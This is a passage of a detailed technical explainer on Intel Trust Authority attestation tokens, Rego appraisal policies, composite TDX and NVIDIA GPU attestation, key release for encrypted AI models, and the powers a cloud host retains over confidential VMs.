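| appraisal | Method "default", version 2 | Probably that only the built-in policy ran, though Intel's list of claims has no entry for this line |
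| eat_profile, intuse | Intel's list of claims, "generic" | Fixed labels, the same for every machine |
| nvgpu | Overall result true | The GPU evidence passed NVIDIA's checks |
| attester_advisory_ids | Six advisories | The platform lacks fixes for published vulnerabilities |
| attester_runtime_data | A nonce, "aaaaa", and a public key | Data from the application in the TD |
| attester_tcb_date, attester_tcb_status | 14 May 2025, OutOfDate | The platform's patch level is too old |
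| attester_type, cvm_compliance_status | TDX, "not_provided" | The service has not matched the TD's initial contents to a cloud company's published values |
| dbgstat | Disabled | The host cannot use debug mode to read the TD's memory |
| pce_svn, sgx_tcb_comp_svn | 11 and an array | Version numbers behind the patch grade |
| platform_instance_id | A 32-digit ID | Apparently identifies the physical machine, so a reader could recognise it in other tokens |
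| tdx_collateral | Hashes, a processor code, data set 21 | Which of Intel's data files the service used |
| tdx_is_debuggable, tdx_is_migratable | False, false | Debug mode is off, and the TD cannot move to another machine |
| Measurements and identifiers, from tdx_mrconfigid to tdx_rtmr3 | Hashes, or zeros where unused | Values for the reader to compare with reference values |
| tdx_report_data | A hash | Ties the application's data to the quote |
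| tdx_td_attributes and the lines that spell it out | One setting on, the rest off | The active setting concerns memory pages that the TD has not yet accepted |
| tdx_tee_tcb_svn, tdx_seamsvn | An array and 263 | More version numbers |
| tdx_xfam | A bit mask | Which optional processor features the TD may use |
| ver, verifier_instance_ids | 2.0.0, five IDs | The token version, and the parts of the service that handled the request |
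| exp, iat, nbf | 1781642837, 1781642537, 1781642537 | Valid from 20:42:17 to 20:47:17 UTC on 16 June 2026 |
| jti, iss | A UUID and the portal's address | The token's own ID and its issuer |

The token expires after 300 seconds, as do Intel's samples from 2023 and 2024. Kostal and colleagues print Intel's sample alongside one from Microsoft's verifier, which is valid for eight hours. A short lifetime limits how long anyone can reuse a token, but it doesn't indicate how old the machine's patches are.

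The sample lacks verifier_nonce, the claim for the service's own nonce, and both policy lists. Intel's *Author a custom policy* (2023) says the lists are absent when only the built-in policy ran, so no customer's rules were applied to this machine.

A relying party that checked only the signature would accept this token, and one that followed Intel's advice might accept it too. Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023) lists the minimum checks: the nonce if there is one, the signature, the expiry time, the lists of matched and unmatched policies, and the debug flag. The sample has no service nonce, and it would pass the signature, expiry and debug checks. Because the policy lists are missing, software that refuses a token only when it finds an unmatched policy would accept this one, while software that requires a particular matched policy would refuse it.

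Intel's minimum does not include the TCB status or the measurements, presumably because Intel expects a policy to cover them.

### Appraisal policies

An appraisal policy is a set of rules that a customer writes in the policy language Rego and uploads to the service. Intel runs it with Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine. The result is true or false, and the service lists the policy's ID in the token as matched or unmatched. A customer can store up to ten policies.

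Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024) describes two ways to choose which policies apply. The customer can link policies to the access key that the client software uses, or the client can name up to ten in its request. If the client names any, the service ignores the linked ones.

The built-in default policy always runs as well. For SGX and TDX, it checks that the quoting enclave is genuine and up to date. If this check fails, the service returns an error and no token. Customers cannot see or change the policy, and Intel warns them never to rely on it alone because it does not assess whether the attester is trustworthy.

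Policies come in two versions. A version 1 policy covers one kind of TEE, and renaming a claim requires a separate "token customization" policy. Version 2 entered preview in June 2024 and became generally available that September. A version 2 policy can set conditions for a TD together with a GPU or a TPM, and can add custom claims. Intel still supports version 1 but plans to phase it out.

If a version 2 policy contains a rule called `match`, only the conditions in that rule, or in other rules it refers to, affect the result. This makes long policies easier to organise, but if an author writes the debug check as a separate rule and forgets to refer to it in `match`, the policy will ignore debug mode.

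Policies can use only some of the claims. Intel lists 16 for SGX and TDX: the TCB status, date and advisories; five SGX claims (the two measurements, the product ID, the SVN and the debug flag); and eight TDX claims (MRTD, the four RTMRs, the TDX module's signer and SVN, and the debug flag). The list seems incomplete, because several of Intel's version 2 examples also test tdx_mrseam, the measurement of the TDX module. A policy can't test anything the service adds to the token, such as the expiry time, so the relying party has to check that itself.

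The author also needs reference values. Intel suggests that the easiest way to get them is to attest a known-good copy of the workload and take the values from its token. This is only as reliable as the customer's grounds for believing that copy is good. If someone had already tampered with it, the policy would accept the tampered version and reject the clean one. SGX developers can avoid this problem by getting MRENCLAVE from their build tools.

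### A short policy, traced on the sample

Suppose the model's owner wants to admit only one workload, on a fully patched machine with debug mode off. A version 2 policy for this could be as follows, with the measurements shortened:

```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "91eb2b44..."
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "70c3be9f..."
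    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "3142d247..."
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
}
```

The reference values here come from the sample itself, as if the owner had recorded them earlier from the same workload. On the sample token, the policy works out like this:

1. The result starts as false.
2. The debug flag is false, so the first condition holds.
3. MRTD, RTMR1 and RTMR2 equal the reference values, so the next three conditions hold.
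4. The TCB status is "OutOfDate", so the last condition fails.

All the conditions must hold, so the result stays false. The service would still sign and send the token, with the policy's ID in policy_ids_unmatched. Apart from that entry, the token would look much like one from a machine that had passed.

In April 2024 Intel added an option called PolicyMustMatch to change this. It is false by default. If the client sets it to true in a request, the service issues a token only if every policy in that request matches. In the example, the client would get no token, so a badly written key server could not accept one by mistake.

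The option protects a relying party only if the relying party makes the request. In the passport pattern, the attester makes the request, and a dishonest attester can leave the option off or name no policies. Intel documents no claim that records whether the option was on, so the key server has to check the list of matched policies regardless.

### How late may patches be?

A policy that accepts only UpToDate will lock out many honest machines after each TCB recovery. Intel's *Platform TCB* acknowledges that a relying party may have to accept an out-of-date machine within strict limits to keep its business running. Since November 2023 policies have been able to set such limits, and Intel gives four examples. Applied to the June 2026 sample, they disagree:

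| Rule | Setting in Intel's example | Result for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable TCB date | 15 February 2023 | Match |
| Current patches, or a grace period after the TCB date | 7 months | No match, because the period ended on 14 December 2025 |
| Only certain advisories allowed | Three older advisories | No match |
| Certain advisories forbidden | The same three | Match |

Intel's settings are examples, and the two that accept the machine do so because they are old. A fixed date or a list of forbidden advisories gets weaker with every new vulnerability unless somebody updates it, while the grace period tightens automatically over time.

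A machine whose advisory list is empty or missing satisfies both advisory rules, because it has no advisory outside the allowed list and none on the forbidden list. Combining these rules with one on the date or the status is safer.

According to a comment in the grace-period example, both conditions must hold, but the code accepts a machine that meets either one. The code matches Intel's description of the policy, so the comment is probably wrong. The date condition ignores the status, so a platform with the status Revoked and a recent enough date would match if the service issued it a token.

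Other example policies in Intel's documentation could never match a real token. A version 1 example requires the TCB status "OK", which is not a possible value. A version 2 example puts quotation marks around claim names, so the engine compares the name itself with the expected value. These mistakes are safe because the policy rejects everything and its author soon finds out. An error that made a policy accept tokens it should reject would be harder to notice, so testing on a machine that should fail is at least as useful as testing on one that should pass.

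### Whose policy did the machine match?

Anyone with a business email address, including an attacker, can open an account and write a policy. A policy that requires only that debug mode is off would match almost any TD, and its ID would appear in the token under policy_ids_matched. No documented claim identifies the account that requested the token. A relying party must therefore check policy_ids_matched for the ID of a policy it knows, rather than accept any match.

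An account's administrators can change a policy without changing its ID, so a familiar ID doesn't guarantee that the policy is the same. In 2023, a relying party that wanted to confirm this had to download the signed policy from Intel with an administrator's access key. Intel warned that such a key could compromise the customer's whole configuration, so it was risky to give to an outside party. By mid-2024, the tokens in Intel's policy documentation included a hash of each policy next to its ID. A relying party can store the hash of the version it has reviewed and refuse a token with any other hash.

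### Releasing the key to an AI model

Intel's worked example of key release (Intel, 2024) uses the passport pattern. A TD holds an encrypted machine-learning model, and a key broker stands between the TD and the vault that stores the decryption key.

1. Software in the TD creates an RSA key pair, keeps the private key, and supplies the public key as user data when it requests a token.
2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a token with the public key in attester_held_data.
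3. The TD sends the token to the broker and asks for the model's key.
4. The broker verifies the token and compares its claims with the rules stored for that key.
5. If they agree, the broker asks the vault for the model's key. The vault can apply further rules of its own.
6. The broker creates a temporary AES key, encrypts the model's key with it, and encrypts the temporary key with the public key from the token.
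7. The TD uses its private key to recover the temporary key, then the model's key, and decrypts the model.

The broker must encrypt its reply with the public key inside the token. If it accepted a key that arrived separately, an attacker could send a copy of a genuine token with their own public key and read the reply. When the broker uses the key from the token, only the TD can decrypt the reply, so an attacker who copies the token can't read it.

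The owner's protection can fail at step 4. The next table lists the checks the broker needs, what could go wrong without each, and how the June 2026 sample would do on them.

| Check | Risk if the broker skips it | The sample token |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, with a key from Intel's known address | Anyone can forge a token | Would pass |
| Expiry | An attacker can use a token from before the machine's latest known flaws | Passes until 20:47:17 |
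| Nonce | An attacker can get a new token for an old quote | Has no service nonce |
| Policy ID and hash | The rules may be the attacker's own | Lists no policy |
| Debug flag | The host can read the decrypted model | Passes |
| TCB status | The host may be able to exploit a known flaw | Fails |
| Measurements | Any program in a genuine TD can get the key | Depend on the owner's reference values |

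The owner can put the last three checks in an appraisal policy, and the broker then only has to confirm that this policy matched. Or the broker can make the comparisons itself, as Intel's broker does in step 4. This keeps the rules under the control of whoever guards the key.

A nonce from the service lasts 120 seconds, and a token lasts 300. If a broker requires both the nonce and an unexpired token, the quote is at most about seven minutes old when the key request arrives. Key wrapping makes an old quote less dangerous because the reply is useless without the original TD's private key, but that key might have leaked since the quote was made.

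Intel's broker can also use the background-check pattern, as Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) explains. The TD then asks for the key without a token, and the broker requests the token itself, which lets it choose the policies and set PolicyMustMatch.

The example is a demonstration and would be unsafe in production. Its vault is a development tool that Intel says should not hold real secrets. The setup turns off the check on the broker's TLS certificate and gives the workload the broker's administrator password in an unencrypted file. Someone who obtained that password might not need an attestation token. Intel says it chose this setup to make the demonstration easy to configure.

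### Tying the token to the connection

Key release is protected against stolen tokens because the broker encrypts its reply to a key inside the TD. Many other uses of attestation lack this step. For example, a person using a hosted AI model sends a prompt over an ordinary TLS web connection, and might first ask the server for a token.

An attacker could set up an unprotected server, fetch a token from a genuine TD that runs the right software, and pass it to the user. Every check in the table above could succeed, including the one on measurements. The token would prove that a suitable TD exists somewhere, but the user's prompt would go to the attacker.

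The remedy is to include something in the quote that identifies the connection. *Verification by Default* (18 May 2026) describes a commercial example from SCRT Labs, the company behind the Secret Network blockchain. SCRT Labs, which published the paper, offers confidential virtual machines called SecretVMs and has built Intel Trust Authority into those that use TDX. Each of these has a web address ending in /ita_jwt that returns a token on request. The report data in the token contains the fingerprint (a hash) of the machine's TLS certificate.

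When a client connects, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The client fetches the token over the same connection, verifies it, and compares the fingerprint in the token with the fingerprint it computes from the server's certificate. If they match, the server holds the attested TD's private key. An attacker in the middle fails this test because they have the TD's token but not its private key.

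This works only if the private key never leaves the TD. The fingerprint cannot show that, since software that sent a copy of the key to the operator would produce the same fingerprint. The client has to know which software is running and what it does with the key, so it still has to check the measurements. The fingerprint also stays the same as long as the certificate does, so it is little evidence of when the hardware made the quote. SCRT Labs plans to let clients request attestation for each session and to give them finer control over freshness.

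Developers need no Intel account to use the feature. SCRT Labs supplies its own access key and a default appraisal policy, and Secret Network's documentation says that the service checks the default token against that policy. The company that runs the platform therefore also writes the rules that its machines have to pass. SCRT Labs describes its guiding principle as "verification should not require trusting the operator", but Intel's signature confirms only that the service applied the policy. A client that accepts a match with the default policy is still trusting SCRT Labs to have made the rules strict enough.

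By default, Intel returns a token even when the quote fails the policy, although the documentation suggests that the token depends on the quote satisfying the policy. A client should therefore check that the policy's ID is among the matched IDs before treating a SecretVM token as a pass.

A customer can replace the default with their own access key and policy, and the endpoint can return several tokens, each for a different policy. SCRT Labs suggests that an operator, an auditor and a customer could each have one. A client who doesn't want to depend on the operator's configuration can get the raw quote from the SecretVM and send it to Intel under their own account and policy. They would still need to compare the fingerprint in the quote with the certificate on their connection.

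## Who verifies the NVIDIA GPU?

NVIDIA verifies the GPU. In the June 2026 sample token, the passing result for the GPUs comes from the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and Intel Trust Authority copies it into the token. A company that relies on such a token is therefore relying on Intel and NVIDIA to each check their own hardware.

### Why a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

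Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which need the data in plaintext in their own memory. TDX protects the TD's memory, but not the GPU's memory or the PCIe connection between the TD and the GPU, where the host can read or alter traffic. NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, to close this gap.

NVIDIA has published few details of the mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of it by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and running them with an H100. Data reaches the GPU in four steps:

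1. During start-up, NVIDIA's driver in the CVM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM).
2. Both sides derive keys from the secret, 44 in all on an H100, with separate keys for different channels and directions.
3. The CVM encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the GPU can reach.
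4. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory.

A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space as an attacker might. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. They could not tell what the remaining 1,042 fields do because NVIDIA does not document them.

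Researchers testing a machine with AMD processors found that NVIDIA's driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU but leaves most of the information about the command queue in plaintext. A hostile host can therefore see when commands run, and it might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the queue's pointers. The weakness is in the exchange between the driver and the GPU, so it probably affects TDX machines too. Attestation doesn't reveal this kind of weakness, because the GPU is running exactly the firmware that NVIDIA expects.

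All of this assumes a sound CVM. The CVM holds the weights before the GPU receives them, shares the session keys with the GPU, and can configure it. An attacker inside the CVM can read everything, however well the GPU protects itself. Intel (2026) therefore says that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. Intel's service can attest a GPU by itself, but Intel recommends composite attestation, in which one request covers the TD and its GPUs.

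The protection also depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an H100 does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the direct link between GPUs, so H100s that work together must exchange protected data through the host. Its Blackwell successors encrypt both. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside, so an H100 can pass attestation without memory encryption. A relying party that wants this encryption can require a Blackwell chip through the token's `hwmodel` claim.

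### Composite attestation, step by step

Intel and NVIDIA had already presented a joint design when Intel Trust Authority launched, as Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues describe. Intel (2025) dates the first preview to June 2024. The current procedure is as follows:

1. Intel's client software passes a nonce to NVIDIA's software and receives an attestation report and a certificate chain from each GPU.
2. The client separately collects a TDX quote.
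3. It sends both kinds of evidence to Intel Trust Authority in one request.
4. Intel's service verifies the TDX quote in the usual way and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
5. NRAS appraises the GPU evidence and returns its own signed token.
6. Intel's service verifies the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and puts the contents in the `nvgpu` section of its own token, which it then signs.

Gu and colleagues examined how NVIDIA's verifier software for CVMs appraises a GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. That key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier then downloads two Reference Integrity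 Manifests (RIMs), signed files of expected values, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. It compares the report with them record by record.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its keys, decides which keys to revoke, publishes the expected measurements and judges whether the GPU passes attestation. Intel leaves customers to judge a TD's measurements, but customers have no independent source for the correct hash of NVIDIA's firmware.

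Intel's sample lists NRAS's web address as the issuer in each GPU's claims. It includes only the claims and a SHA-256 digest for each GPU, not NVIDIA's signature, so anyone reading it depends on Intel to have checked NVIDIA's token and copied its claims correctly. A relying party that wants NVIDIA's signature can have the evidence sent directly to NRAS.

NVIDIA says that NRAS runs in an attested enclave, but a reader can't confirm this from Intel's sample token. NVIDIA also says that it collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity. In composite attestation, Intel sends the request, so NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's IP address, but the evidence still identifies the GPU.

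### No answer from NVIDIA, no token

If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel's service returns an error and no token, even if the TDX quote is valid. Intel's nonce can also expire during a long delay. Intel advises developers to have the client retry. It also strongly recommends that production workloads send an NVIDIA access key with each request, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one and may limit the number of requests. Customers may therefore need an arrangement with NVIDIA as well as Intel.

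Intel's service can instead use a local verifier to appraise the GPU evidence without calling NRAS, which removes one dependency on NVIDIA while the client is waiting. The local verifier still gets the RIMs and certificate status from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA still decides which firmware is acceptable and which GPUs to revoke. A long outage of the NVIDIA services that provide this data could presumably still stop attestation. In June 2026, the local verifier's error handling did not yet match that of NRAS, and Intel was still working on it.

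One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel and its customers have validated the service with the H100 and the Blackwell B200. The client software also lists the H200 and B100, and Intel says other models may work but it has not verified them. The C version of the client stops with an error if any GPU in the machine is of an unsupported type.

### Does it work on Google Cloud?

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, reports that composite attestation did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. CENSUS tested early-access machines with TDX and H100 GPUs, attributed the failure to compatibility problems, and linked the two attestations manually instead. A server in the TD put a hash of its TLS certificate in the TDX quote, much as SecretVMs do, then attested its GPU through NRAS and sent NVIDIA's token over the TLS connection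 secured by that certificate.

The client could then be confident that NVIDIA's token had come from the attested TD. But the server chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client had to trust the software in the TD to use a new one.

Support for composite attestation on Google Cloud is probably better now. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists CVMs with an H100 as available in three zones and says that Google's CVMs work with Intel's verifier. Intel says the combination of TDX and the H100 is supported, supplies an adapter for TDs on Google Cloud, and lists Google Cloud among the platforms whose TEEs can include GPUs. None of these statements expressly confirms that composite attestation works on Google Cloud, and Intel's June 2026 guide to GPU attestation mentions only "certain" cloud companies. A customer should try a composite request on the exact machine type before designing a key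 server around it.

### One bad GPU out of two

Intel's guide includes an example in which one of two Blackwell GPUs fails. The table gives the claims that matter most.

| Claim | Meaning | GPU-0 | GPU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match NVIDIA's expected values | success | comparison-fail |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match` | Whether the driver's reference file is for the version the GPU reported | true | false |
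| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-version-match` | The same for the VBIOS | true | false |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the report's signature is genuine | true | true |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the nonce sent to the GPU | true | true |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | true | true |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debug facilities are on | disabled | disabled |
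| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | Driver version | 590.48.01 | 590.48.01 |

GPU-1 is a genuine NVIDIA device with a valid certificate and a fresh report, but its measurements are wrong. This makes `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, the combined result for all the GPUs, false. The service still issues a token, so a key server receives one even when NRAS has rejected a GPU. If NRAS is down, the key server receives no token.

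Two checks in one of Intel's example policies would each catch the failure. The first requires the overall result to be true. The second requires every GPU in the token to have secure boot on and a `measres` value of "success".

The first condition fails because the overall result is false, so the policy does not match. Without that condition, the loop would still reject the request. GPU-0 passes both tests, but GPU-1 has secure boot on and the wrong value for `measres`, and a single failing GPU stops the policy from matching.

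Intel's other examples rely mostly on the overall result. Eight of Intel's nine policies for this token format also test individual GPUs, but five of those eight would accept GPU-1 without the line about the overall result, because GPU-1 passes their other tests, such as those for the report's signature, the driver version and the presence of reference values.

The claim's name could be misleading, because "overall" covers only the GPUs. In the June 2026 composite sample, the claim is true even though the TD's patch status is OutOfDate. A composite policy therefore also needs conditions for the TD in the same `match` rule.

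Requiring "success" is also safer than excluding a particular failure value. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives "fail" as the failure value of `measres` in version 3.0 of its claims. Intel's example has the same structure as version 3.0 but contains "comparison-fail", which NVIDIA lists only for version 1.0. A policy that rejected only "fail" would have accepted GPU-1.

Checking each GPU listed in a token doesn't reveal whether one is missing. If a TD has eight GPUs and its software sends evidence for seven, every GPU in the token may pass while the workload also uses the eighth. Intel's Go and C clients collect evidence from all the supported GPUs they find, but that only helps if the TD is running an unmodified client. The relying party can compare the number of GPUs in the token with the number it expects, and it should check the TD's measurements in any case.

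### Does a mismatch mean tampering?

A failed comparison means that NVIDIA doesn't recognise the GPU's state as a good one, which can happen even when nobody has tampered with the GPU. NVIDIA gives the example of Hopper GPUs with faulty memory. Its technicians can permanently switch off a bad memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not treat the change as valid, so a repaired GPU fails attestation until somebody updates the driver. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* adds that the search for a reference file can fail because the installed driver or VBIOS version is not supported for confidential computing.

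Neither explanation fits Intel's example very well, because its two GPUs have the same driver and VBIOS versions and so should have had the same reference files. Intel probably made the example by editing a passing token, since the GPU IDs match those in its passing sample. For a real failure, Intel suggests checking each GPU's claims and then deciding whether to keep that GPU in use, quarantine it or take it offline. The key server can refuse to release the model's key before anyone has found the cause.

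### What ties this GPU to this TD?

A composite token contains one verdict on a TD and another on a set of GPUs. These verdicts don't prove that the GPUs are attached to the TD, because Intel's client collects the evidence for each independently. Intel's description of the architecture even allows for a GPU in a remote server.

The nonce is weak evidence that the GPUs are connected to the TD. In Intel's sample, both GPUs have the same nonce, which shows that they answered the same challenge, but the TD's own data contains a different one ("aaaaa"). Even a shared nonce would prove only that the evidence was fresh, because an attacker could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another computer and return that GPU's report.

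Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out a substitution like this in *TEE.fail*. They presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own to applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDs. The applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The researchers could already forge TDX quotes, so the attack does not show that an intact TD can be fooled this way. But once the TDX evidence was false, nothing in the GPU evidence revealed the substitution.

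The encrypted session ties the TD to the GPU more strongly, because the driver in the TD shares the session keys with one particular GPU. If the driver works as intended and the report comes from that same GPU, the attested GPU is the one running the workload. A remote relying party can't observe any of this, because the sample token has no claim about the session.

Sources differ on whether the GPU enforces attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU agree on their keys during start-up, before attestation. After attestation, the user of the CVM decides whether to put the GPU into the "ready" state it needs to run workloads. CENSUS notes that the attestation report doesn't record this state.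 The difference between the accounts may come from the GPU generation. Gu and colleagues traced the sequence in running code, so their account is the better guide for the H100. At least on that GPU, software in the TD determines whether to wait for attestation.

The whole connection therefore depends on the software in the TD, above all on NVIDIA's driver. As CENSUS explains, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, interfere with the SPDM session and still produce a valid report. The claim names are confusing, because a token in which every "driver RIM" claim is true doesn't show whether somebody has modified the driver in the TD.

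Proof of the driver's integrity has to come from the TDX measurements, but a kernel measurement won't cover a driver that a script installs later, as CENSUS's set-up script did at first boot. CENSUS suggests using either Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures files as the system uses them, or dm-verity, which checks a whole disk image against a known hash. Whichever one the model's owner uses, the appraisal policy has to compare the resulting measurement with a reference value. Otherwise the TD and the GPU can both pass attestation even if an attacker supplied the driver between them.

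*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds the GPU evidence more tightly to the TDX evidence. Software in the CVM obtains NVIDIA's signed report on the attached GPUs, then embeds it in the user data of the TDX quote. Intel's hardware signature then covers the GPU report too, so nobody can later pair the quote with a different report. A compromised TD could still embed a report from another computer, because the TD's software chooses which report to embed.

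A customer of Intel Trust Authority could include a hash of the GPU report in the data supplied with the quote. The relying party would then need the report itself to check it against the hash.

### A draft standard for composite tokens

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format that different verifiers could use to report on a TD and its GPUs. The second revision, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, July 2026), is written for machines on Microsoft Azure and defines a token with separate results for the TD, the guest operating system and each GPU. In May 2026 the IETF listed the previous version as an individual submission, so the format is a proposal from six people and not yet a standard.

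Under the draft, a relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has found every component trustworthy and has established that they belong together. A single bad GPU would therefore keep the model's key from the whole machine, whereas Intel's current guide lets a relying party judge GPUs one at a time. The set of GPUs must also stay the same, because the token describes only the moment when the client collected the evidence. The operator therefore has to prevent GPUs from being added to a running machine.

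The draft has a claim called `ear_all_submods_bound` that reports whether the components are connected, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". Intel's current sample has no equivalent. A key server could use the claim to refuse a TD and a GPU that merely appear in the same token. But the claim is optional, and the draft's one-sentence definition doesn't specify how a verifier should prove the connection, so two verifiers could report "true" on different grounds.

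The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This suits the H100, whose NVLink traffic is unprotected, but it rules out using the encrypted links that Blackwell GPUs offer. A model too large for one GPU must pass data between several, so the assumption excludes an important use of an eight-GPU machine.

In the draft's sample token, the overall status and the status of each component are "affirming", a positive result. Yet the token also shows the TD as OutOfDate, with two security advisories, and lists the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware among items for which NVIDIA's reference files had no entry. These values may be only illustrative. If real verifiers produced such tokens, a key server that read only the overall status would release the model's key to an unpatched machine.

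The draft's new `ear_nvidia_purpose` claim records the context of the GPU's attestation, which allows for an expected change in how GPUs connect to TDs. Its value in the sample is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", after another name for the staging buffer, but the draft also mentions "CC-TDISP". TDISP is a PCIe standard for admitting a device into a TEE, and TDX Connect is Intel's technology for using it with TDs. An admitted device can read and write the TD's private memory without a staging buffer. The claim would let a relying party tell the two arrangements apart and refuse a result meant for the wrong one. The draft does not explain whether a verifier could use TDISP to prove that a particular GPU belongs to a particular TD.

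## What does the cloud host still control?

Intel signs the attestation verdict, so a cloud company can no longer sign a false one about its own machine. Before the service launched, Deshpande and Yeluri, both of Intel, described this as a "separation of duties" between the cloud company and the verifier, a phrase they took from Microsoft.

The host still owns the machine, and it supplies some of the software that runs inside the TD. This leaves it with several powers:

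| What the host controls | What limits the power |
|---|---|
| The TD's virtual firmware | MRTD changes if the firmware changes, but somebody has to know the right value |
| On Azure, the paravisor, a Microsoft layer inside the TD that supplies the evidence | The quote covers a hash of it |
| When to patch the TDX module and the processor | The token reports the TCB status |
| Physical access to the machine | Nothing in the quote |
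| Where the machine is | Nothing in the quote, though Google publishes a registry of its hosts |
| Whether the TD runs at all and can reach the verifier | Nothing |

*Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, by Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, examines how much a customer can check without trusting the cloud company. It divides the checks on a CVM into four levels, each building on the one below: the hardware, the firmware, the kernel, and the whole operating system with its applications. The researchers examined the AMD-based CVMs of the three major cloud companies in March 2024. A customer who trusted the cloud company could reach the fourth level on all three, but one who didn't could reach only the second level on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the first on Google Cloud and none on Azure. According to the paper, a third-party service such as Intel Trust Authority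 cannot help a customer reach a higher level, because it depends on the same features of the cloud.

The scores are for AMD machines in 2024, and Google and Microsoft have both published more about their software since. But third-party verifiers have the same limit with TDX. They can check a closed program's hash against a list, but that doesn't show them what the program does.

### Who decides which firmware is right?

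The virtual firmware is the first code to run in a TD. It can read the TD's memory, loads the operating system, and records the first measurements of what it loads. Malicious firmware could therefore load one kernel and record the hash of another. The TDX module guards against this by measuring the firmware into MRTD before the firmware runs.

Intel built Trust Domain Integrity to check the firmware and the kernel together. It entered beta in March 2025, became generally available that June, and works with TDX machines on Azure and Google Cloud. It is a ready-made set of rules that a customer's appraisal policy can call. The policy passes in a list of reference values, and the rules return the matching MRTD value, if any, and the secure boot status. The policy then determines whether those results are acceptable.

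The list must contain at least one MRTD value. According to Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025), the customer can get it in two ways. On Google Cloud, they can import values from Google's published catalogue. On either cloud, they can run Intel's client software on a machine they believe to be good and record what it reports. Intel (2026) lists this as an important use of the client and calls the machine a "known-good environment".

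Intel's service compares the hashes under both methods, but somebody else determines which hash is right:

| Layer | Source of the reference value on Google Cloud | Source on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| TDX hardware and module | Intel | Intel |
| Virtual firmware | Google's catalogue, or the customer's recording | The customer's recording |
| Kernel | The customer's recording | The customer's recording |
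| Applications | The customer | The customer |

A recorded value is only as trustworthy as the machine it came from, and the customer rents that machine from the company being checked. The recording still helps detect later changes and firmware altered for a single machine. A customer could strengthen this check by recording values from several accounts and regions, since a host targeting that customer would have to alter all of those machines.

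The labels in a policy can make a recorded value look more official than it is. In Intel's example, the reference value is labeled with a firmware release ("4.1") and a cloud provider ("azure"). When the value matches, the policy copies both labels into the token. The labels are only what the policy's author typed, so "azure" is not evidence that Microsoft endorsed the firmware.

### What Google publishes

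Google signs a document called a launch endorsement for each release of its firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, the endorsement contains the expected MRTD values and a hash of the firmware file, which anyone can download from a public storage bucket. A customer can therefore confirm which firmware file the TD started with and that Google endorsed it.

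The endorsement lists a separate MRTD for each permitted configuration, because the measurement includes the TD's memory layout. A customer who records values by hand would presumably need one for every memory size they rent. Google also upgrades the firmware when a machine resets, so a recorded value may stop matching after a reset.

Intel solved this maintenance problem in June 2025 by letting policies use Google's values directly and keeping them up to date automatically. But this means Google can add a new firmware release to the accepted list without the customer doing anything. A cautious customer can log the MRTD in each token and investigate any new value.

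Google's signature doesn't show that the firmware is harmless. The code is based on an open-source project, but when someone asked on the Google Cloud Community forum whether they could build the firmware from public source and reproduce the measurement, the accepted answer was "Not currently". The answer dates from 2025 or earlier. AWS already allowed this check on its AMD machines in 2024, when Scopelliti and colleagues built the firmware from source and got the same measurement as in the attestation report.

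### The claim cvm_compliance_status

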